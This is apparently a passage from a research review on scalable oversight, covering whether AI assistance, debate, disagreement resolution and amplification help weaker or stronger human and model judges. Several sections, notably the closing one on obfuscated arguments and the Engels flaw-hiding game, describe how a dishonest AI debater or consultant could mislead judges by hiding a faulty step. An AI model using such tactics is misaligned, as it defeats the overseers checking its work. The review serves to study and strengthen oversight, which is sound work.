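Routing did not recover the lost opportunity. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even after they picked the best routing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model alone. Confidence was often a poor guide because a model could give the same wrong answer every time. For example, this kept the simplest routing rule from using 39 human corrections of Sonnet's errors on unsafe instructions to the household robot.

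### A similar assistant with a different result

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had earlier tested a similar way of suggesting answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI, more than 420 online raters, and 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. They dropped one dataset from the routing tests because the AI was almost perfect on it. On the rest, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and groups of raters 49.9%.

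Routing raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, individual raters scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. The assisted score was slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly.

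| Study and assistance | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: evidence only | +8.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Jain and colleagues: evidence, reasoning and verdicts | +15 points | about −16 points |
| Shi and colleagues: three candidate answers | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Shi and colleagues: smaller questions | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |
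| Xu and colleagues: two candidate answers | +17.4 points | +5.3 points |

Both increases in the last column could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues still describe their result as over-reliance, because assistance did not help significantly when the AI was wrong. This is a looser use of the term, since raters' accuracy on those questions did not fall, as it should have if they had often abandoned correct answers for wrong advice.

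One likely reason for the difference from Shi and colleagues' result is that these 122 questions were very hard, so people who get few right alone have few correct answers to lose. An unsure AI may also list the right answer second, although raters tended to stick with its first suggestion. Unreliable suggestions can do little damage on questions that weak overseers almost always get wrong, but they can stop these overseers from making useful corrections where their own judgment is reasonably good.

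All participants were lay raters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might produce very different results, especially on graduate-level science questions. Their study therefore shows how one kind of assistance affected weak raters on difficult material, but not whether strong raters would have gained less.

### When people are better than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Pooling can show whether assistance has different effects when people are stronger or weaker than the AI. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's contribution.

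Assistance helped people more when the AI was better than they were alone. In those cases, it improved their performance by 0.74 standard deviations on average, though they still did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, assistance improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, and the two together did better than either alone.

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, AI help raised people's scores more on the task where they were weaker, but people and the AI together outscored the AI alone only on the task where people were stronger. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%, a gain of 14 points over people alone. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, a gain of 9 points.

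Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which would help expert overseers. But the experiment compares two tasks, one with birds and one with hotel reviews, using participants from the same pool. Birds may offer more visible clues for checking an AI's answer than hotel reviews do. In the experiment on guessing ages from faces, where people of different ability did the same task, the more able ones were no better at telling good advice from bad.

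In their newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more when the AI was stronger than they were. But crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less than other participants. If crowdworkers are usually less skilled, this counts against the idea that AI helps weaker people more. They may also have gained less because they had less reason to make an effort or took part in different kinds of experiment. The analysis doesn't separate these explanations, and the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

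The two analyses also differ on explanations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one people gained more when the AI explained its answers. Neither average shows whether explanations also made people miss more of the AI's mistakes, as they seem to have done in the fact-checking study. A developer choosing an assistant for raters would need to measure that separately.

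### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure each rater's unaided accuracy and then give an assistant to some raters at random. A brief search found no experiment of this kind on judging AI output, although one may exist. The closest experiments used other tasks. People judged photographs in the study of faces and wrote a business email in the study by Cruces and colleagues.

Jain and colleagues may already have some of the data. Some people in their ten groups had also taken part in the first, unaided round, and the researchers spread them evenly across the groups. They could therefore compare each assistant's effect on people with high and low first-round scores, using the unaided group to measure how much low scorers improved without an assistant.

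That comparison would be rough because the researchers used no more than 28 first-round ratings from each person. The score of someone with a true accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so many people would end up in the wrong skill group by chance. This would make any real difference between strong and weak raters harder to detect.

An experiment designed to answer this question would need more ratings per person and many items that the assistant gets wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a rater who checks 100 randomly chosen answers sees only about five mistakes. That is too few to tell whether a rater who corrects three of them is careful or lucky.

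## Debate before weaker and stronger judges

Most of the assistants in the rating experiments were a single AI, and people often missed its mistakes. Debate adds a second AI with an incentive to point them out. Whether this helps weaker judges more depends on whether they can recognise a mistake they could not have found alone once a debater describes it.

### How consultancy and debate work

Consultancy starts with a question and two possible answers. In the version Kenton and colleagues used, the consultant argues for an assigned answer and replies to the judge's questions. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. They ran every question twice, assigning the consultant a different answer each time.

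In debate, two AIs each defend a different answer to a question. Both write an argument in every round, either at the same time or one after the other. They can plan in private, but the judge reads only the arguments. After the last round, usually the third, the judge picks an answer.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller to a patient on blood thinners, and a judge must decide whether the advice is safe. A consultant defending the advice can talk about the usual dose and never mention bleeding. In a debate, the opponent can bring up the dangerous interaction, and the first debater then has to deny it or explain it away. A novice judge doesn't need to already know about the interaction, but she still has to decide which debater is right about it.

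Both protocols also have an "open" version. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other must argue the opposite side. The open versions are closer to real use, because a chatbot normally gives the answer it considers best. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the model that Kenton and colleagues used chose correctly 84% of the time. When it chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its correct choices.

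### The claim behind debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Their central claim was that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. A liar has to keep a false story consistent under attack, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If that is right, two AIs trained to win debates would both learn that honesty is the best strategy.

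*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the idea with a game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They make claims about parts of the picture, and at the end each can show the judge a single pixel.

In the example, the honest player points to a long, floppy ear. The liar says the ear is pointed. The honest player replies that if it were, part of the head would be visible where the image shows brick. The liar then says that the animal is behind the bricks, which implies an edge that is not there, and gives up. The honest player can keep narrowing the dispute until one pixel would settle it.

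Nobody could identify a dog from one pixel alone, so the debate lets the judge reach a conclusion far beyond her unaided ability. The honest player won most of these informal games. But Irving and Askell warn that the honest player's advantage may depend on the liar being human, since people struggle to invent many consistent details quickly and an AI might not.

The judge also has to understand why the pixel matters. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments she could not have thought of, and she changes her mind when a debater exposes one of her biases. A weak judge may accept whatever fits her biases, and debaters would then win by exploiting them. If so, debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

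They call this threshold "only intuition". Debate could work only partly across a very wide range of judge ability, and on some questions the threshold could be too high even for strong judges. A dishonest debater might also win by hiding a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to check.

In one of the researchers' own trials, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, the researchers solved the problem by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

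If judges need a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate, debate could narrow or widen the gap between a weaker and a stronger judge. If both meet the minimum, the weaker judge has more mistakes to correct and may catch up. If only the stronger judge meets it, that judge improves while the weaker one stays the same or gets worse. An average over judges above and below the minimum would hide this difference.

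### Hidden texts and visible ones

The early experiments, whose results Kenton and colleagues summarise, mostly used reading-comprehension questions about a long text that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Parrish and co-authors found in 2022 that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and co-authors reported in 2023 that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Khan and co-authors got good results with language models as debaters in 2024.

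The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from supplying evidence rather than from helping judges to assess it. Hidden texts are also a poor test of skill, because strong and weak readers both have to guess about a story they have not seen and so are nearly equal before the debate.

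Kenton and colleagues tested other kinds of weakness with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models judged. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four did better when the researchers gave them the text than when they judged a debate about it.

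Without a hidden text, the results depended on the judge.

| Judge | Compared with the debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | The same model | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, as we would expect if judges need some minimum ability to benefit from debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself, so it had little to learn. The benefit for GPT-3.5 was small and could be due to chance, given that several comparisons were made. Language models may also be unusually bad at judging debates, because their training mostly rewards answering questions directly.

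Debate outperformed consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it.

### Judges that check what the critic says

Elasky and colleagues used a form of debate in which no AI has to defend a view it rejects. A "proposer" solves a problem and argues for its solution. A "critic" reads the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. All three can see the whole problem, which is either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

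The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. The researchers also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the others said.

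| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Verdicts the judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |
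| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |

(The first row has two figures because the gain depended on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.)

The judge's own solve rate does not predict who gained, since the judges that benefited include the one with the highest rate and the two with the lowest. Comparing rates across the two tasks is also misleading, because the logic puzzles are much harder. Among the three judges of code, only the strongest gained, which widened the gap between it and the other two, but three pairings with different debaters are weak evidence.

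Two other things did predict the result. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good. The successful judges also tested the critic's objections, for example by working out what a program did with an input that the critic said would make it fail. The unsuccessful judges often just noted that the critic disagreed, and they checked less than they had without a critic.

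In the successful pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, but hardly changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. The reduction in wrongful approvals matters most for training, since approving a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

Debate raised the judges' scores to within three points of the critic's own, but there is little sign that the judges added anything. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict and skip the judge. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment did not test dishonest critics.

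Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict either. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. At least on these tasks, debate worked much like the written critiques that OpenAI's researchers had given to human raters.

Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

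### Resolving the disagreement instead

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debate asks too much of weak judges. They propose that the two AIs try to settle the dispute themselves. The process starts with two consultants that have independently given different answers:

1. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they really disagree.
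2. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
3. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.
4. The judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

Simplified slightly, their formula for the judge's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}\approx P_{\text{agree, right}}+P_{\text{split}}\times q$$

Here *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the consultants still disagree. In a debate they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. If a weak judge has a *q* of 50% and a strong one has a *q* of 90%, their accuracy differs by 40 percentage points in a debate, but by only 1.6 points if the consultants still disagree on just 4% of questions.

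In the experiments, the consultants agreed at least 96% of the time. When they agreed, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement resolution therefore greatly narrows the gap between weaker and stronger judges by leaving them almost nothing to decide.

The main test used 620 cases in which the consultants started with different answers and exactly one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. They averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate.

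Without help the judges averaged 19.6%, but most of that improvement is less impressive than it looks. Unaided judges had to choose among all the options in a multiple-choice question. The consultants narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right, so random guessing would score 50%, and debate did no better. Before any discussion, the stronger consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so anyone who knew which consultant was stronger could have beaten both protocols by copying its answer.

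Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the judges by their unaided accuracy on each set of questions. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups.

This result compares two kinds of AI help with each other, so it isn't evidence that AI help favours weak judges. Suppose debate raises a weak judge's accuracy by 10 points and disagreement resolution raises it by 16, while a strong judge gains 25 points from debate and 22 from disagreement resolution. The weak judge would do better with disagreement resolution and the strong judge with debate, but the strong judge would gain more from either kind of help.

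The evidence for the ranking is weak. On one of the three sets of questions, the two small judges differed by only two correct answers out of 126. The result also comes from one pair of consultants, because the judges who worked with the other pair did not differ enough in ability.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants reason honestly. If one lies convincingly and the other gives in, they will present the judge with an agreed wrong answer. The same happens when two honest consultants persuade each other of a wrong answer. A judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer will rarely catch either kind of error.

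### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) is the largest new study of human judges. It includes 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them.

The questions concerned scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Participants first said whether they believed a general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and concluded the flights weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

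The starting figure is low partly because Carro and colleagues wanted about half of their judges to hold the false general belief, so they could test whether debate corrected people as well as whether it misled them. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will usually pick the false specific statement too. The 45 people with a false belief were right only 20% of the time, which pulled the average well below the 50% expected from guessing. A group with fewer misinformed people would have started higher and had less to gain. With only 92 people, the final 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing.

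The published percentages imply the following counts.

| General belief | Right before the debate | Right after it | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (47 people) | 29 | 33 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| False (45 people) | 9 | 20 | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |

The gap between the groups fell from 42 points to 26, which is levelling. But both groups corrected about a third of their mistakes. The misinformed group gained more because it had twice as many mistakes to correct, as the model of advice predicts for judges who use advice equally well. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

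Overall, people changed 35% of their wrong answers and only 11% of their right ones, so they could tell good arguments from bad to some extent and were not simply guessing again.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Among 80 other people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. This group's accuracy had started about ten points higher than the debate group's, and more of its members held true beliefs, so it had less room to improve.

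### Why comparing people with models is not a test of skill

Carro and colleagues also tried eight language models as judges. With no instructions about what to believe, most of them already knew the facts.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

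The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed statistical significance. The other proprietary models showed no clear change, and two more open models got slightly worse.

These models are "weaker" in the title because they are weaker than the debaters, but the people had the lowest unaided accuracy of all the judges on these questions. The study doesn't establish that debate helps weaker judges most, because the people and the models differed in much more than skill. The researchers had balanced the people by belief, while the models in the table had whatever beliefs they had acquired in training. Debate can add little when a model can already answer the question, and the models may also have had little practice in judging debates.

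The researchers tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing the models to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but three other proprietary models showed no clear change, so room for improvement was evidently not enough to guarantee a gain. These results are also hard to interpret, because a model instructed to hold a false belief may keep it just to follow the instruction.

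In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people and models judge debates about COVID-19. Models playing the part of people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. These are final scores rather than gains, but they are another reason not to treat "people" and "weaker models" as two points on one scale of skill.

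### Different beliefs, similar skill

The part of that study with human judges separates belief from accuracy more clearly. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after questioning two debaters.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
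|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The two groups started out almost equally accurate and gained almost equally from debate. Together with Carro and colleagues' results, this suggests that a false belief affects how much a judge gains from debate mainly by lowering her starting accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues also report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The difference is much larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate. It does not show that debate improved mainstream judges' accuracy three times as much.

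Consultancy did the most damage when the judge had been right and the consultant was wrong. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these cases, which makes them of limited use as a check on the consultant. Mainstream judges kept it in 40% of cases and sceptics in 61%.

### Voting among several judges

If one judge is too weak, a developer can ask several and take the majority verdict. Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about when this works. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

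$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

The majority is right 64.8% of the time when *p* is 60%, but only 35.2% of the time when *p* is 40%. Voting therefore has its own threshold, because it raises accuracy only when *p* is above 50%.

Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by sorting 216 of their participants into groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Among groups in which most members held a false general belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

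In another of the experiments, group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. People were nevertheless more confident after the discussion.

Panels of models gained little from voting, and increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no clear difference. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are far from independent. Seven-judge panels drawn at random from five different models, with varied personas, did improve from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the question.

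A company might use voting to get accurate judgments from weak raters, but only if debate or some other help first makes the typical rater right more than half the time. On questions where most raters share a misconception, adding raters would make the outcome worse.

### How success falls as the gap widens

These experiments show what happens with particular judges and debaters. Engels looks for a general rule. In that framework, an overseer plays a game against the system it is overseeing, and its chance of winning is

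$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

*E_G* is the overseer's rating at this game, and *E_H* is the opponent's. Equally rated players each win half the time, while an overseer rated 100 points lower than its opponent wins 36% of the time.

Skill at the game is not the same as general ability, which Engels measures by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The proposed link between the two has three parts:

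$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below a general ability of *g*₁, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points of skill at the game. Above *g*₂, the player already plays as well as possible. In noughts and crosses, for instance, two perfect players always draw, regardless of their general ability.

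The slope *α* can differ between the two sides, and this difference determines how well oversight keeps working. In a game where one AI hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it, skill at hiding flaws rose faster with model capability than skill at finding them. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful against the judge, probably because each faced an equally improved opponent. At a gap of 400 points, oversight therefore succeeds more often in debate than in the other three games that Engels tested, though all four success rates fall further when the system under review is even stronger.

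The lower plateau is a mathematical version of Irving and Askell's threshold, except that the rise above it is gradual rather than sudden. Gemma 7B may have been on that plateau, since it gained nothing from debate even when the debaters had a text it lacked.

Debate helps weaker judges more than stronger ones if accuracy rises more slowly with ability when judges read a debate than when they work alone. Testing this requires measuring the same judges both with and without debate. Engels measured them only with debate and found that stronger judges scored higher. That doesn't settle whether debate helps weaker judges more, because stronger judges also do better without any help.

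### Why the weakest judges may not gain most

The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified probably favour different judges. A weak judge is more likely to know less than the critic and so have more to learn from it, while a strong judge is more likely to be able to check what the critic says. If both conditions matter, judges in the middle would gain the most, because they still need the critic's help and can also test its claims.

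Debate may help judges of middling strength most. In the results from Kenton and colleagues, the only judge to benefit when no text was hidden from it was one of the two in the middle. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest the same pattern. If it holds, debate would narrow the gap between middling and strong judges but widen the gap between the weakest and the middling. The human experiments are too small to show this pattern. Carro and colleagues did find that people who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than confident people, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

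How weak a judge can be and still benefit from debate also depends on what the debaters end up disputing. If they disagree over whether a drug's leaflet warns against taking it with blood thinners, a novice can check the leaflet as well as a pharmacist can. The novice gains more from the debate because the pharmacist already knew about the warning. If the debaters agree about the warning but dispute whether a low dose makes the risk negligible, the pharmacist can weigh the evidence, while the novice has to guess based on which debater sounds more convincing.

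## Breaking tasks into parts a weaker human can check

The debaters had narrowed the dispute about the drug leaflet to a question a novice could check by reading a few lines, so she could settle it as well as a pharmacist could. Amplification deliberately produces such questions by splitting a hard question into easier ones.

### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It repeats four steps:

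1. A person receives a question and asks a series of simpler subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give that final answer directly.

The improved model can then answer harder subquestions, which lets the person tackle harder questions in the next round. At the start, the model answers at random, so the person has to answer a few easy questions alone. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves them time.

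One of the tests in the paper amounts to following a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a machine always shuffles 64 cards in the same way, and a chart shows where the card in each position goes after one shuffle. The task is to find where the card that starts in position 5 ends up after eight shuffles.

In the first round, the person uses the chart twice to answer questions about two shuffles, and the model learns to answer such questions directly. In the second round, the person asks where position 5 goes after two shuffles, and the model answers 12. The person then asks where position 12 goes after two more and gets 40, so 40 is the answer for four shuffles. Once the model has learned to answer questions about four shuffles, the person can combine two of its answers to cover eight. The number of shuffles the model can handle doubles each round, but the person never has to put more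 than two answers together.

The model learned five tasks of this kind almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real questions well. To decide which of two transit systems a city should build, for example, a person might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, and would then have to decide how much each matters.

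### Why there may be a threshold

A person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out any calculation a computer can by following simple rules one at a time. Supporters of amplification hope that reasoning in general works in a similar way. If it does, a large enough team could reach any answer that sound reasoning can reach, as long as its members can reliably split questions and combine answers. Skill beyond that would speed up the work but wouldn't expand the range of questions the team could eventually answer.

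Some minimum must exist, because otherwise a developer could start with an overseer that answers at random and amplify it into an expert. A simple invented model shows how sharp the minimum could be. Suppose that every question splits into two halves, and that the overseer splits it and combines the answers correctly with probability *c*. Three copies of the model answer each half independently, and the overseer needs at least two of them to be right. If each copy is right with probability *a*, the accuracy on the larger question is

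$$a'=c\,(3a^2-2a^3)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least two of the three copies are right. It is squared because both halves must be right. If the overseer answers the smallest questions correctly with probability *c* as well, and the model learns perfectly from each round, accuracy changes as follows.

| Overseer's reliability at each step (*c*) | 1 part | 32 parts | 1,024 parts | 8,192 parts |
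|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 94% | 94% | 87% | 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold is about 95.3%. Above it, asking three copies removes errors as fast as the overseer adds them, so accuracy holds steady however large the question is. Below it, errors build up until almost every answer is wrong. Real copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the true threshold would probably be higher.

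A threshold differs from both levelling, where the gain from assistance falls with skill across the whole range, and skill complementarity, where it rises. Suppose no overseer could answer the 8,192-part question without assistance. The 97% overseer then gains nearly as much from amplification as the 99% overseer, while the 94% overseer gains very little. A study comparing the 94% and 97% overseers would find strong skill complementarity, but one comparing the 97% and 99% overseers would find almost equal gains. A study using short tasks could miss the threshold, since the 94% overseer is only 9 points behind the 97% overseer on a 32-part question.

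Critics of amplification doubt that reliability at each step is enough. A team could correctly carry out every step of an unfamiliar algorithm without any member understanding what the algorithm does. Even if everyone acted in good faith, nobody could tell whether the result served a harmful purpose.

### People who see only one piece

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the overseer could look at only small parts of a document when needed, which would let a person supervise work on a document too long to read in full. A short passage may also leave less room for a persuasive but misleading argument. But a passage read alone can seem to mean something different from what it means in context.

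The research non-profit Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An "expert" was someone who had read a whole film review by Roger Ebert. One expert made a clearly true or clearly false claim about the review and supported it with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be sound. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

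The analysis covered 49 claims, 25 of them false, and 2,722 individual judgments.

| What participants evaluated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The step-by-step method caught 24 of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Applying other rules to the same judgments gave scores between 55% and 67%. The difference between 65% and 69% could also be due to chance.

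Participants in Ought's experiment disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem when one bad step invalidates the whole argument. They also struggled to notice missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details spread across the review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show this. A stronger overseer who saw only the same quotations might have made the same mistake. Ought did not sort its participants by skill, so we can't tell from the experiment whether more skilled ones would have done much better.

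Ought also ran relays, in which people worked on a problem one after another, each picking up from the previous person's notes. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists these experiments as "relay programming". In *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalls sometimes spending ten minutes just reading the notes, with no time left to add anything. The participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that weaker contributors' success may depend heavily on how well someone else has divided the work.

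### Whether assisted non-experts can match experts

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts who chatted with a model beat both the model's score and their own unaided scores on MMLU. They did the same on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, under a time limit. These results are encouraging, but beating those scores is a lower standard than matching specialists.

A later experiment compared non-experts with experts directly. For *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 19 non-experts and 11 expert programmers, six of whom had won medals in national or international olympiads. The participants had to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems, each of which had failed at least one test. Sometimes they received the original program, and sometimes a version that an AI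 had divided into short functions, each with a description of its purpose.

To teach the AI to divide programs usefully, the researchers measured how quickly people repaired different versions and asked what had helped or hindered them. The AI used these examples to criticise and revise its own divisions, and then chose the best. The researchers also checked that dividing a program did not change its output on the test cases, so the assistance did not include the repair.

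| | Non-experts | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved from the original program | 30.0% | 56.7% | 26.7 points |
| Problems solved from the divided program | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7 points |
| Increase in repair speed | 3.3 times | 2.4 times | |

Assisted non-experts did slightly better than unassisted experts, solving the equivalent of 19 problems instead of 17. That is a success by the standard of sandwiching, but it isn't levelling, because both groups solved ten more problems with assistance and the gap between them stayed the same. Assistance removed ten of the experts' 13 failures and ten of the non-experts' 21. In the model of advice, a judge with fewer mistakes to correct gains less unless she uses the help better, so the equal gains suggest that experts made better use of the divided programs. Non-experts did catch up somewhat in speed.

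With only 30 problems, a real difference of one or two problems between the groups' gains would be hard to detect. Still, the experiment shows that assistance is less likely to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger people when they cannot copy the assistant's answer.

It also gives some reason to doubt that, in amplification, the person who checks the parts is the best one to choose them. When people guessed which of two ways of dividing a task would be more helpful, they were right only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given examples of past repairs, was right 62.5% of the time.

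### Flaws that nobody can locate

The programmers could run their code to see whether it worked. Most arguments can't be tested this way, so a dishonest AI could split a question in a way that hides the flaw in its argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could do this on every physics question they had studied. Barnes and Christiano called the result an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

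Their simplest example concerns a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater nevertheless argues that it has none, and splits the argument into two claims:

- The number has no prime factor below some value *X*.
- It has no prime factor above *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot identify a false one without finding a factor, which is far harder than running the test. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the chosen claim again. A judge who checks individual steps will almost always find them sound.

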